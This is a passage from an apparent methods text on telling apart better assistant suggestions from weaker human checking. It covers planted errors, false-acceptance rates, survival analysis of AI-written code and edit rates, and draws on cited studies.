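An average can also hide people who moved in opposite directions. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Each time, respondents rated whether using an AI assistant led them to spend more or less time on tasks such as writing, testing and reviewing code.

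For reviewing, 40% gave a higher rating the second time, 23% a lower one and 38% the same. For testing, 42% went up and 22% went down. Neither change in the average was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks into two groups, they found a significant shift from creating code towards checking it.

The written answers were just as divided. One engineer recalled using the tools six months earlier "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable. The first engineer may have learned where the tools are reliable, while the second may have had problems with their output or begun to use them for riskier work.

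These are people's own impressions, and Vella and Blincoe suggest that some engineers may not think of judging a suggestion as "reviewing". By the second survey, 82% of participants had also changed their combination of tools. Still, the results are a good reason to look at each user's change in reading time or comments and not just the average. If half of a team stops checking and the other half checks twice as much, the team's average stays the same, but errors will get through in the first half's work.

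### The same traces on work of known quality

Comments and reading times are much more useful when someone knows how good the reviewed work was. A company could take a random sample of pull requests from before and after the rise in approvals and have experts list the faults in each, without telling them which period it came from or what the original reviewers wrote. It could then calculate the share of those faults that the original reviewers had raised.

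Suppose the experts find 200 faults in each period, and reviewers had raised 100 of them in the first and 78 in the second. The share raised fell by 11 points, from 50% to 39%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Better code can't explain this fall, because the share already accounts for the number of faults. If reviewers had raised half of the faults in both periods, and the later pull requests contained fewer faults, the fall in comments would reflect better code.

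Reading time helps interpret a fall in the share. If reviewers spend much less time on changes of the same size and kind, and also miss more faults, lower scrutiny is the likely reason. If they read for as long as before, they may have noticed the faults and decided to let them pass, which would mean their standards had dropped. The company could ask some reviewers soon after the review whether they had seen the problem.

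This would still not rule out Case C, because the later faults may have been harder to see. Experts can compare faults of a similar kind, such as missing permission checks, but one missing check may be better hidden than another. The comparison is most reliable when reviewers at both dates review the same code with the same faults. Agents will rarely make identical mistakes a year apart, so someone would have to insert the faults deliberately.

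## Planting errors to measure how many users let through

A company can rarely calculate the false-acceptance rate, F, from its ordinary logs because it doesn't know which suggestions were bad. It can measure F directly by showing users a few deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many they accept. If users accept 120 of 1,200 planted errors, F is 10% for errors of that kind.

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on how well they find them, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many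 planted images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

### How to plant an error

The assistant's own past mistakes are the best source of planted errors, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Experts should first confirm that each planted error is wrong. In a coding test, a "wrong" suggestion that works in the user's program would make F look too high. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how a poor answer key can distort results. AI assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when researchers scored people's readings of medical images against the original labels, but only from 78.4% to 80.8% when they scored the 27 unambiguous cases against an independent standard.

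A stored mistake seldom fits the file a user is editing. The software can instead alter a live suggestion, for example by reversing a comparison, but this produces only simple errors. To plant subtler errors, the company can give users prepared tasks, though users may behave less naturally on them.

The software should plant errors at random times, so that users cannot predict them and the errors fall on both easy and difficult work. A planted suggestion needs the same format and delay as any other, or users may learn to recognise it.

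If the user accepts the error, the software has to remove it before it reaches real work. Removing it immediately is safest, but that counts a user who accepts first and checks afterwards as having missed the error. The company could leave the error in place until the user runs the tests or tries to commit the code (save it to the project's shared history), and block the commit if the error is still there. That would measure how many errors survive the user's own checks, but some users would lose time hunting for a bug the company planted.

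The company should tell users afterwards which suggestions were planted. After the update, it repeats the test with a second set of errors that are equally hard to spot, since users may remember the first. In case one set is harder than the other, it can give half of the users set 1 before the update and set 2 after it, and the other half the reverse.

Planted errors should not count towards the acceptance rate. They also should not be in the training data, because a model rewarded for acceptance would learn to imitate the ones that users accepted.

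### Clover: planted errors in a programming class

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tried the method on university students. They built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, and had it include some lines that didn't fit what the student was trying to do. A student who needed to count upwards with "count++" might see "count--", which counts downwards. The analysis covers 55 students who had up to an hour for one programming exercise. Students passed a check if they ignored the planted line, or if they changed or deleted it straight after accepting it.

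Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab also tended to fail a larger share of the checks. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures put the students in the same order. But part of this correlation arises because Clover's acceptance rate includes the planted lines. Suppose a student sees 50 suggestions, 10 of them planted, and accepts 12 of the 40 ordinary ones. Their acceptance rate is 24% if they reject every planted line and 44% if they accept every one, even though they accept the same ordinary suggestions either way. Hutchison and colleagues don't report how many checks each student saw, so readers can't tell how much this inflated the correlation. Calculating the acceptance rate from ordinary suggestions alone would remove the inflation. Some correlation would probably remain, since students with a low standard accept more lines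 of both kinds.

Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.26) and, with 55 people, only borderline significant. Students took an average of 12.2 seconds to act, far longer than it takes to read one line of code, so they probably spent much of that time thinking about the exercise.

Failed checks were also barely related to how well students did on the exercise (ρ = −0.17). Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, perhaps because they accepted lines quickly and relied on the tests to expose mistakes. A student could accept "count--", see a test fail, and still finish with a correct program. Few scores fell between complete success and failure, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

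### Old errors and new errors

In the running example, the company plants the same kinds of errors before and after the update, all based on the old model's mistakes. F then rises from 10% to 13.7% in Case B and stays at 10% in Cases A and C. The test misses Case C because only the new model's errors are harder to spot. To detect it, the company must also plant errors drawn from the new model's own output:

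| | Old model's errors, before | Old model's errors, after | New model's errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (better suggestions) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Case B (lower standard) | 10% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Case C (more plausible errors) | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

These two sets of errors can separate Case A from Case C, which the frozen model could not do. If F is 10% for both sets and the acceptance rate has still gone up, users must be seeing more good suggestions or accepting a larger share of them.

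The company can find out which by also planting suggestions that it knows to be good, which measures the correct-acceptance rate, H. It can then rearrange the formula for the acceptance rate to find the share of good suggestions:

π = (acceptance rate − F) / (H − F)

This gives (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.50 in Case A and (0.35 − 0.137) / (0.67 − 0.137) = 0.40 in Case B. The company can also use F and H to work out whether users have become worse at recognising bad suggestions or just more willing to accept suggestions.

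The formula is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the current ones. If the company planted the old errors in Case C, it would enter an F of 0.10 instead of the true 0.183. The formula would then give a π of 0.50, and the company would conclude that the suggestions had improved when only the kind of error had changed.

### Some errors are much harder to catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how much F depends on the type of error. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that had supposedly come from an AI, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves, modelling them on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task.

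Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's definitions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. The same workers, doing the same job, therefore had an F of about 18% for wrong digits and 69% for broken definitions.

A shift in the mix of errors can therefore look like a change in users. If F is 18% for wrong digits and 69% for broken definitions, a set of errors that is 80% wrong digits and 20% broken definitions gives an overall F of about 28%, while an even split gives about 44%. A company should report F separately for each type of error, then weight the results by how often the assistant makes each type. The same applies to good suggestions, because some are harder to judge than others. In the experiment, workers could recognise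 one table's figure as correct only if they knew a technical accounting distinction, and just 21% judged it correctly.

Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to correct any figure they called wrong. These workers accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Making rejection more work had much the same effect as lowering the standard in Case B. If an update changes how much work it takes to reject a suggestion, F may rise for reasons unrelated to how users regard the assistant.

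People also differ widely. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians, mostly medical students, labeled the medical terms in patients' notes. The software is old, but the study is a useful comparison because many labels were filled in beforehand and some were wrong. Most users accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Skill did not explain the difference, because the user who accepted 58% had scored above average in an earlier stage without pre-filled labels, while the one who accepted 8% had scored below average.

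Some of those mistakes were obvious on a second look. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, and ten users accepted it.

The software produced those wrong labels itself, but the researchers also planted errors by marking words that were not medical terms, such as "sister". They took these from the real output of two other programs. Users who saw these errors kept 33% of them on average. No users in the other groups marked the examples the paper lists, so the suggestions were almost certainly the cause. Users who kept more of the planted errors also tended to accept more of the wrong labels (ρ = 0.70), which is some evidence that a person's response to planted errors reflects how they treat an assistant's real ones.

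Experienced users make fewer errors than inexperienced ones when suggestions are wrong, but they still make many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

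Other medical studies report much lower figures, partly because they measure something else. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and, two weeks later, with AI advice. They report that wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. This figure measures only the harm done by the advice, because it excludes cases in which the expert was already wrong. F includes those cases, so the two figures are not comparable.

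### How many planted errors a test needs

The change in Case B, from 10% to 13.7%, is small enough to disappear in random variation. The usual formula for the number of planted errors needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₂ − F₁)²

F₁ and F₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For rates of 10% and 13.7%, the company would need about 1,200 planted errors before the update and another 1,200 after it. With 200 in each period, it would miss the change about four times out of five.

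Case C is easier to detect if the company plants the right errors. About 270 old errors before the update and 270 new ones after it would be enough to distinguish 10% from 18.3%.

As in the frozen-model test, responses from the same user are not independent, so the company needs a larger sample than the formula gives. Beck and colleagues estimated from earlier data that their experiment needed 25% more responses for this reason. The same allowance would raise 1,200 responses to 1,500. If users differed as much as Levy's clinicians did, the company might need more. It can recover some precision by testing the same people in both periods.

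A large company can reach these numbers with little disruption to each developer. The average developer in the study by Ziegler and colleagues saw about 1,870 completions in four weeks. If one suggestion in 500 is a planted error, each developer sees about four errors in that time, and 400 developers together see the 1,500 needed. A team of 20 would need about a year and a half, and the assistant would probably have changed again by then. Small teams would do better to put many errors into a short session of prepared tasks.

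### Rarity and suspicion

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so adding some makes them more alert. This hardly matters in the running example, because 600 of every 1,000 suggestions are already bad and the company adds only two. But if one pull request in 1,000 contains a serious security flaw and the company plants one in every 100, reviewers would see such flaws 11 times as often. They would probably then catch a larger share of them than they would without the test.

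For airports, that is a benefit. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe the increase in apparent threats as the most important use of threat image projection. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) similarly concluded that planted images kept screeners vigilant but gave it little information about how to improve their training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office with later updates. A company that wants to measure F rather than raise vigilance should plant errors sparingly and at the same rate in both periods. The measured F may still be too low, but the comparison between periods remains fair.

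Users may also recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their airport, where screeners had detected 88% of such images. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because the weapon lay in an impossible position or where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the weapon was inside a bag. The researchers expect unrealistic images to be easier to spot, so screeners would probably catch fewer than 88% of real threats.

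Comparisons can still be valid despite this problem. Screeners who detect more planted images also do better in a separate certification test, so the images measure something about their ability. But if the planted errors became more realistic between two periods, F would rise even if users were just as careful.

Gaps in the records can also distort a trend. GAO found that airports' reports of their planted-image results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. If the missing results come from the busiest airports, or from a company's busiest teams, the remaining figures may look better than they should.

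How much users' suspicion matters probably depends on what they are told. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some workers saw three correct figures at the start, and others saw three wrong ones but weren't told they were wrong. Both groups then treated the remaining seven tables in much the same way. Levy and colleagues propose alerting users whenever they accept a planted error, which would probably have a stronger effect. The alerts may be good training, but the company would then be measuring the behaviour of people it had just warned.

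The company can check whether planting errors changes how people work by leaving a random group of users without them. If that group accepts the same share of ordinary suggestions as everyone else, the planted errors have probably not changed people's behavior.

### Consent and harm

Hutchison and colleagues did not tell their students about the planted lines in advance, because a warning would have defeated the purpose. The students were volunteers who could earn the same extra credit without using Clover, and the university's ethics board had approved the deception. Employees usually have no such ethics review, and they cannot easily refuse to use their company's software.

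A reasonable compromise is to announce that test suggestions will sometimes appear, without saying when. If the company does this well before the first measurement, any extra caution should affect both periods about equally. The company should also promise not to judge individuals by the results. Four planted errors a month are far too little evidence for a performance review, since a single lapse puts a person's F at 25%. Employees who expect to be punished would also have reason to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

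Some errors are too dangerous to plant in live work, such as a command that deletes customer data or a wrong dose in a message to a patient. The software meant to remove the error can fail, or the user can copy the text elsewhere first. A simulated inbox is safer for testing AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, most of which used simulated messages or real ones with the patients' identities removed. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. A test should therefore count an error as accepted only if it is still there when the clinician sends the reply.

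## Following accepted code and text: survival and later edits

Planted errors show how users respond to mistakes that the company chose. The company can also track what happens to the suggestions that users accept in their ordinary work. If, after an update, users delete or rewrite less of what they accepted, the suggestions may have improved. But people change code or text only when they look at it again, so the same result can mean that fewer of them went back to check.

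### How to measure survival

A survival study follows each accepted line until somebody changes or deletes it. For pull requests, timing usually starts when the code enters the shared codebase. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored because their full lifespan is unknown.

Suppose users accept 100 lines and change 10 of them in the first month. Another 30 lines are so recent that the company has only one month of records for them. In the second month, users change 6 of the remaining 60. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares that survive each stage:

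(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 6/60) = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

Treating the 30 recent lines as permanent survivors would give 84%, and leaving them out would give 77%. In general, the estimated share of lines that survive to time t is:

S(t) = product, over every time tᵢ up to t, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of lines that people changed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unchanged and under observation just before tᵢ. The result, plotted against time, steps down with each change.

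Ignoring censoring is especially risky in a before-and-after comparison. If nothing about the assistant or its users had changed, 90% of the lines accepted a month ago would still be intact, compared with 81% of those accepted two months ago. The newer lines would seem better only because people had less time to change them.

Researchers usually compare two groups by estimating a hazard ratio with a Cox model. The hazard is the rate at which people change lines that have survived so far. If developers change 1 in 1,000 surviving human-written lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.76 for AI-written code means that they change 0.76 in 1,000 surviving AI-written lines. A ratio below 1 means that the AI-written code lasts longer.

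### Code from agents in open-source projects

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the worry that agents' code is disposable: that teams merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. They took 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories from the AIDev dataset and tracked the 648,959 lines those pull requests added. The pull requests dated from before August 2025, and tracking ran to the end of that year, so every line had at least five months of follow-up. They compared agents' code only with human code in the same repository, because some projects rewrite code more often than others.

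They also gave every pull request the same total weight, however many lines it added. To show why, they describe a repository with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Developers have changed 91% of the added lines, but the figure falls to 1% when every pull request has equal weight.

The hazard ratio was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.87) for supervised assistants, which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. These were GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks more independently, the ratio was 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11), not clearly different from human code. Neither result supports the idea that AI-written code is disposable. But when every line counted equally, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07),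 which is compatible with no difference.

The difference also took time to appear. For all agents together, the hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. A company that checks accepted code only after ten minutes or two weeks could miss such a difference.

The result is harder to interpret because the pull requests were merged at different times. The median merge date was 18 June for supervised assistants' pull requests and 9 April for human ones, so the two groups were followed over different parts of the year. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code merged into the same repository in the same month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, and it remains unclear whether the code lasted longer because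 of who wrote it or when it was merged.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

The same team reanalyzed this code in a second paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), to find out how much the answer depended on their method. They started with all 854,139 lines the pull requests had added in the 215 repositories. For most of their main analyses, they removed generated files and code copied from third parties, which left 644,177 lines. They ran 88 analyses, half for supervised assistants and half for Devin, varying how they tracked lines, selected files, counted units, defined a change and chose the human code for comparison.

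The result for supervised assistants mostly held. Of 44 hazard ratios, 42 were below 1. The assistants' code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 analyses and significantly less time in one, with no clear difference in the other 19. The researchers rarely got so many significant results in one direction when they randomly shuffled the labels marking code as human or AI-written. GitHub Copilot accounted for most of the effect, so the finding may not apply to the other assistants.

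For Devin, the answer depended on what the researchers counted:

| Comparison of Devin's code with human code across all repositories | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| Each line counts once, without the largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |

Only the last ratio differed significantly from 1. A single pull request to the pdfme project contained 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's code in the study, and developers changed fewer than 5% of those lines. When every line counts equally, the result depends largely on that pull request.

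The results also depended on how lines were tracked. A simple tracker follows a line by its number in the file, but inserting one line at the top changes the number of every line below it. On a sample of the data, this method recorded changes to 64.5% of human-written lines, compared with 29.0% for a method that recognised the same line after it moved. One of the researchers checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that 36% of the changes recorded by the simple tracker were real, compared with 99% for the better one. Switching to the better tracker changed Devin's hazard ratio in that sample from 1.29 to 0.99, although neither figure differed clearly from 1.

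Generated files distorted the results more. When these files and third-party code were included, developers appeared to have changed 46.5% of human-written lines instead of 25%, and both groups of agents had hazard ratios below 0.4. Most of this code happened to be in the human pull requests, much of it in one bundled file that a project regenerated in bulk.

The conclusion about Devin depended most on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. One commit can rewrite thousands of lines in a project, so those lines are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow, and 15 of the 22 analyses across repositories then showed that developers changed Devin's code significantly sooner than human code. When the researchers clustered by repository, to allow for lines in the same repository changing together, only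 three analyses showed this, no more than shuffled labels would produce.

None of the 22 analyses within repositories found a significant difference between Devin's code and human code, but only 31 repositories contained both. In the main comparison, the researchers could reliably detect a hazard ratio only if it was below 0.32 or above 3.13, so they could have missed a substantial difference.

### Other studies, other verdicts

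Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared agents with people within each repository and found an overall hazard ratio of 1.11, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.45. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines. Those percentages, which seem to contradict a ratio above 1, don't account for the fact that agents' lines tended to be newer and were spread differently across projects.

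The overall rates were similar, but the kinds of change differed. Developers and their tools made corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, to agents' lines at a rate 49% higher than for human lines, but restyled agents' lines only about half as often. Rahman and colleagues tried the same design on their own data and also found no significant overall difference. Their hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models, and neither was significant.

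According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found less favourable results for agents. Popescu's team checked whether the lines in each pull request's first commit were still intact up to three weeks later. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits from any of the five agents studied, though the differences were small. Rahman and colleagues could only approximate this design. They found that 91.7% of human lines survived for three weeks, compared with 88.6% for Devin, 81.8% for Claude Code and 96.1% for Copilot. Within repositories, the only significant difference from human code was that Copilot's code lasted longer.

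Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified AI-assisted code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Commits with such code differed little from human ones after seven days but had attracted more follow-up changes after 30 and 90 days. *Will It Survive?* also found little difference at first, but found that AI code had later been changed less than human code. The two studies measured changes differently, and Mao and colleagues took their human-written code from before each project's first known use of AI. Their AI-assisted code therefore came from a later stage of each project, which may have been busier.

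All of these studies compare AI-written code with human code. To explain a rise in acceptance rate from 30% to 35%, a company has to compare one assistant's accepted suggestions at two dates, and in the meantime its users may have changed how they check code.

### Unread code also survives

Suppose 90% of the good suggestions users accept are still intact after three months, and teams have replaced the other 10% as their plans changed. Only 50% of the bad ones survive, because people find the faults in the rest. At the start of the running example, users accept 240 good suggestions and 60 bad ones per 1,000 shown. Of these, 216 good ones and 30 bad ones survive, or 82% of all accepted suggestions.

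If users in Case B also check less carefully after accepting, more of the bad code will escape notice. Suppose its survival rises from 50% to 65%:

| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Survival of bad code | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | 60 | 50% | 82.0% |
| Case A | 300 | 50 | 50% | 84.3% |
| Case B, same later inspection | 268 | 82 | 50% | 80.6% |
| Case B, weaker later inspection | 268 | 82 | 65% | 84.1% |

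When inspection is weaker, Case B looks almost the same as Case A, but about 53 bad suggestions per 1,000 shown remain in the codebase after three months, compared with 25 in Case A and 30 at the start.

A company that assumed inspection had not changed could calculate the wrong share of bad suggestions:

bad share of accepted suggestions = (survival of good code − overall survival) / (survival of good code − survival of bad code)

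At the start, this calculation correctly gives a bad share of (0.90 − 0.82) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 20%. In Case B with weaker inspection, it gives about 15% if the company still assumes that half of the bad code survives. The company would conclude that the bad share had fallen, when it had risen to about 23%.

Case C can be equally misleading. If users find the new errors as often as the old ones after accepting them, survival falls to 77.4%. But errors that look plausible in a suggestion probably still look plausible in the file. If 65% of them survive, overall survival is 82.1%, almost the same as before the update, even though users have accepted nearly twice as many errors.

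One result from Xia and Miller seems to count against the idea that unread code survives. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, developers changed agents' code at a higher rate relative to human code. Each ten-point increase in the share of unreviewed pull requests went with a rise of about 6% in that relative rate. A likely explanation is that skipping review lets in more faults, some of which people later run into. But review before merging is different from inspection afterwards, and a project may do little of either. The association was also barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics in the model explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

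Whether code survives also depends on where it is. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agents' code people would later change. A file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months predicted this better than the code itself (0.78 against 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Mediocre code may last for years in a file that nobody opens, and all code survives in an abandoned project. A team may also replace an excellent function soon after accepting it because they are redesigning the code around it.

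Some good code is meant to be temporary. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents make it easy to try several versions of a solution before choosing one. If an update encourages programmers to do this, they will delete more of the code they accept, even though the assistant has become more useful to them.

### Comparing one assistant at two dates

A before-and-after study needs to follow individual suggestions. The company should record each suggestion's text and position when the user accepts it, then track that text through moves and renamed files. It should use the same tracker, definition of a change and length of follow-up in both periods. If the company changes the tracker, it can run the new one on the old code too, since the project's history is still available.

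The follow-up of code accepted before the update should end before the update. Suppose users accept code in March, the update arrives in April, and the company follows the March code until June. If users become less careful after the update, they will also inspect the March code less carefully. More of it would then survive, which would hide part of the change in survival between the "before" and "after" groups.

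Even with equal follow-up, one of the periods may contain a major redesign or a holiday. The frozen model helps here, because users accept its suggestions during the same weeks as the new model's. The company can compare the survival of accepted suggestions from both:

| | Frozen model, before | Frozen model, after | New model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 82% | 82% | 84.3% |
| Case B, weaker later inspection | 82% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
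| Case C, errors also harder to find later | 82% | 82% | 82.1% |

In Case B, the frozen model's accepted code also survives longer. Programmers may be inspecting it less carefully, or the project may be in a quieter period. Comparing it with code they wrote by hand in the same weeks can help check for a quiet period, but only partly, because programmers who inspect suggestions less carefully may also reread their own code less.

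A more direct method is to have experts grade a random sample of accepted suggestions as good or bad at the time of acceptance, then follow the two groups separately. If the share of bad code that survives rises from 50% to 65% while the share of good code that survives stays at 90%, people are leaving more errors in place, either because they are checking less or because the errors have become harder to find. By the formula used for planted errors, the company would need about 170 bad suggestions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. If 20% of accepted suggestions are bad, the experts would have to grade about 850 per period.

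The expected changes in overall survival are much smaller. To distinguish 82% from 84.3%, the company would need about 4,200 accepted suggestions in each period if each one were independent. It would need more in practice, because one redesign can remove hundreds at once. The change in Case A is equivalent to a hazard ratio of about 0.86. Rahman and colleagues' main comparison of supervised assistants with people covered 128 repositories and could reliably detect only ratios below 0.63 or above 1.58. A company with 20 projects and a million accepted lines may therefore have too little evidence to detect an improvement as large as the one in Case A.

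The analysis should compare the same projects in both periods, calculate uncertainty by project or team, and report the result with and without the largest changes. It is also useful to examine each project separately, because the pattern can reverse. In one repository in the re-analysis, developers changed 17% of supervised assistants' lines and 93% of human lines. In another, they changed 73% of the assistants' lines and 1% of human lines.

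### Accepting first and checking afterwards

Programmers often accept a suggestion before they have decided whether to keep it. Once the code is in the file, the editor highlights its syntax and marks some mistakes, and the programmer can run it. These users press Tab to start checking the code, and if they reject it, they do so by deleting it a minute or so later.

One way to allow for this is to leave out accepted suggestions that users then largely rewrite. The makers of Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for writing scripts that configure computers, did so in an early study of its use. Its initial acceptance rate was 65.9%, or 49.1% without heavily edited suggestions. If both rates have the same denominator, users heavily edited about a quarter of what they accepted. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, users deleted or substantially changed a similar share of accepted Copilot completions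 within ten minutes.

This correction works well when the only change is that users accept suggestions before checking them rather than after. Suppose users in the running example start accepting another 50 suggestions per 1,000 to try them out, and delete them all within minutes. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 35%, but the number of suggestions that survive for three months stays at 246. Retained acceptance, as a share of suggestions shown, therefore stays at 24.6%, which correctly shows that users are keeping no more of the assistant's work.

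Retained acceptance, which excludes acceptances that users later undo, cannot separate Case A from Case B if users inspect the code less after accepting it. Users in Case A keep 295 suggestions per 1,000 for three months, and users in Case B keep nearly the same number. The measure depends on users looking at the code again.

The company should therefore examine the first few minutes after acceptance separately from the following months. A rise in deletions just after acceptance may mean only that users now check suggestions after accepting them instead of before. A fall could mean that the suggestions need less repair, or that users have stopped checking after they accept. The second explanation is more likely if users also run tests and return to the accepted lines less often.

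### Drafts that need fewer edits

The same question applies to writing assistants, because users usually accept a whole draft and then revise it. Edit distance measures how much they change. Its simplest version is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final text.

Translation agencies have long used similar measures for post-editing, in which a translator corrects the output of a translation program. One common version is:

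edit rate = (words inserted, deleted or replaced + phrases moved) / words in the final text

Agencies also record how long translators take. A fall in editing time or in the edit rate may well mean that the machine output has improved, which is how agencies often interpret it. But translators also become faster with practice, and those in a hurry may leave in mistakes they would once have corrected.

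The number of edits depends on three things:

edits = errors in the draft × share of errors corrected + optional changes

Suppose a translator makes 60 edits to a text of 1,000 words, and later makes only 42 to a similar text. At least three explanations fit:

| | Errors in draft | Errors corrected | Optional changes | Total edits | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60 | 4 |
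| Better draft | 20 | 18 | 24 | 42 | 2 |
| Less rereading | 40 | 18 | 24 | 42 | 22 |
| Fewer optional changes | 40 | 36 | 6 | 42 | 4 |

The edit rate is the same in the last three rows, but the hurried translator leaves 11 times as many errors as the one who received a better draft. In practice, someone who rereads less will probably also make fewer optional changes, so the fall in edits could be even larger.

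The same ambiguity applies to the writers in *Who Owns the Text?*, who revised less with AI assistance. Frequent editing doesn't prove careful checking either. Clinicians in live trials edited nearly all the AI-drafted messages they used, but an edited message can still contain a wrong dose if the clinician changed only the greeting.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how serious a problem was. Changing "count--" to "count++" takes only two characters but makes a program count in the opposite direction. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the answer to a customer's refund request. Renaming a variable throughout a file may take hundreds of characters without changing the program's behaviour.

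### Corrections, preferences and extensions

To interpret a fall in edits, the company needs to know why people made them. A correction fixes an error in the accepted suggestion. A preference edit replaces one acceptable version with another, such as when a programmer renames a variable or a writer chooses a warmer greeting. An extension adds something the assistant was not asked for or could not have known, such as the date of a patient's next appointment.

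Preferences and extensions can account for most changes to code. Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed lines in their study were meant to fix a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the lines. In one project, a single commit changed 128 lines of Devin's code to match the project's style rules. A method that looked only for structural changes counted 17 of those lines.

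Agents make some of these changes themselves, often as part of the same work. When Devin changed its own code, it usually did so within three days of the merge. The researchers examined 20 such commits and found that 14 continued the original task or belonged to a series of similar tasks. A survival study would count the lines replaced in these commits as not surviving, even if nobody had found anything wrong with them.

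Classifying changes automatically is difficult. A set of keyword rules counted the commit that restyled Devin's code as a defect repair because its message began with "fix:". In *Will It Survive?*, a looser version of the rules treated "auth" as a sign of security work and so matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits. As a result, the looser rules classified almost 30% of the commits that changed agents' code as testing or security work, compared with about 4% under the stricter rules.

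An error like that could create a false trend in a before-and-after study. If agents write more of the commit messages after an update, the wording changes, and a keyword classifier may report a different mix of reasons even if the reasons are the same. In the re-analysis, language models agreed with human labels much better than keyword rules did, and about as well as two people agreed with each other. But two people often disagreed, so small shifts between categories are weak evidence of a real change.

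The company can avoid relying on messages by showing reviewers a sample of accepted suggestions together with the final versions. The reviewers decide which changes were corrections and also look for errors that remain. This gives the share of errors that users corrected:

corrections / (corrections + errors left)

In the translation example, the share is 90% for the first text, stays at 90% when the draft improves, and falls to 45% when the translator rereads less. The reviewers have to read the unedited passages as carefully as the rest, because most of the missed errors will be there.

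## Counting bugs, reverts and follow-up fixes
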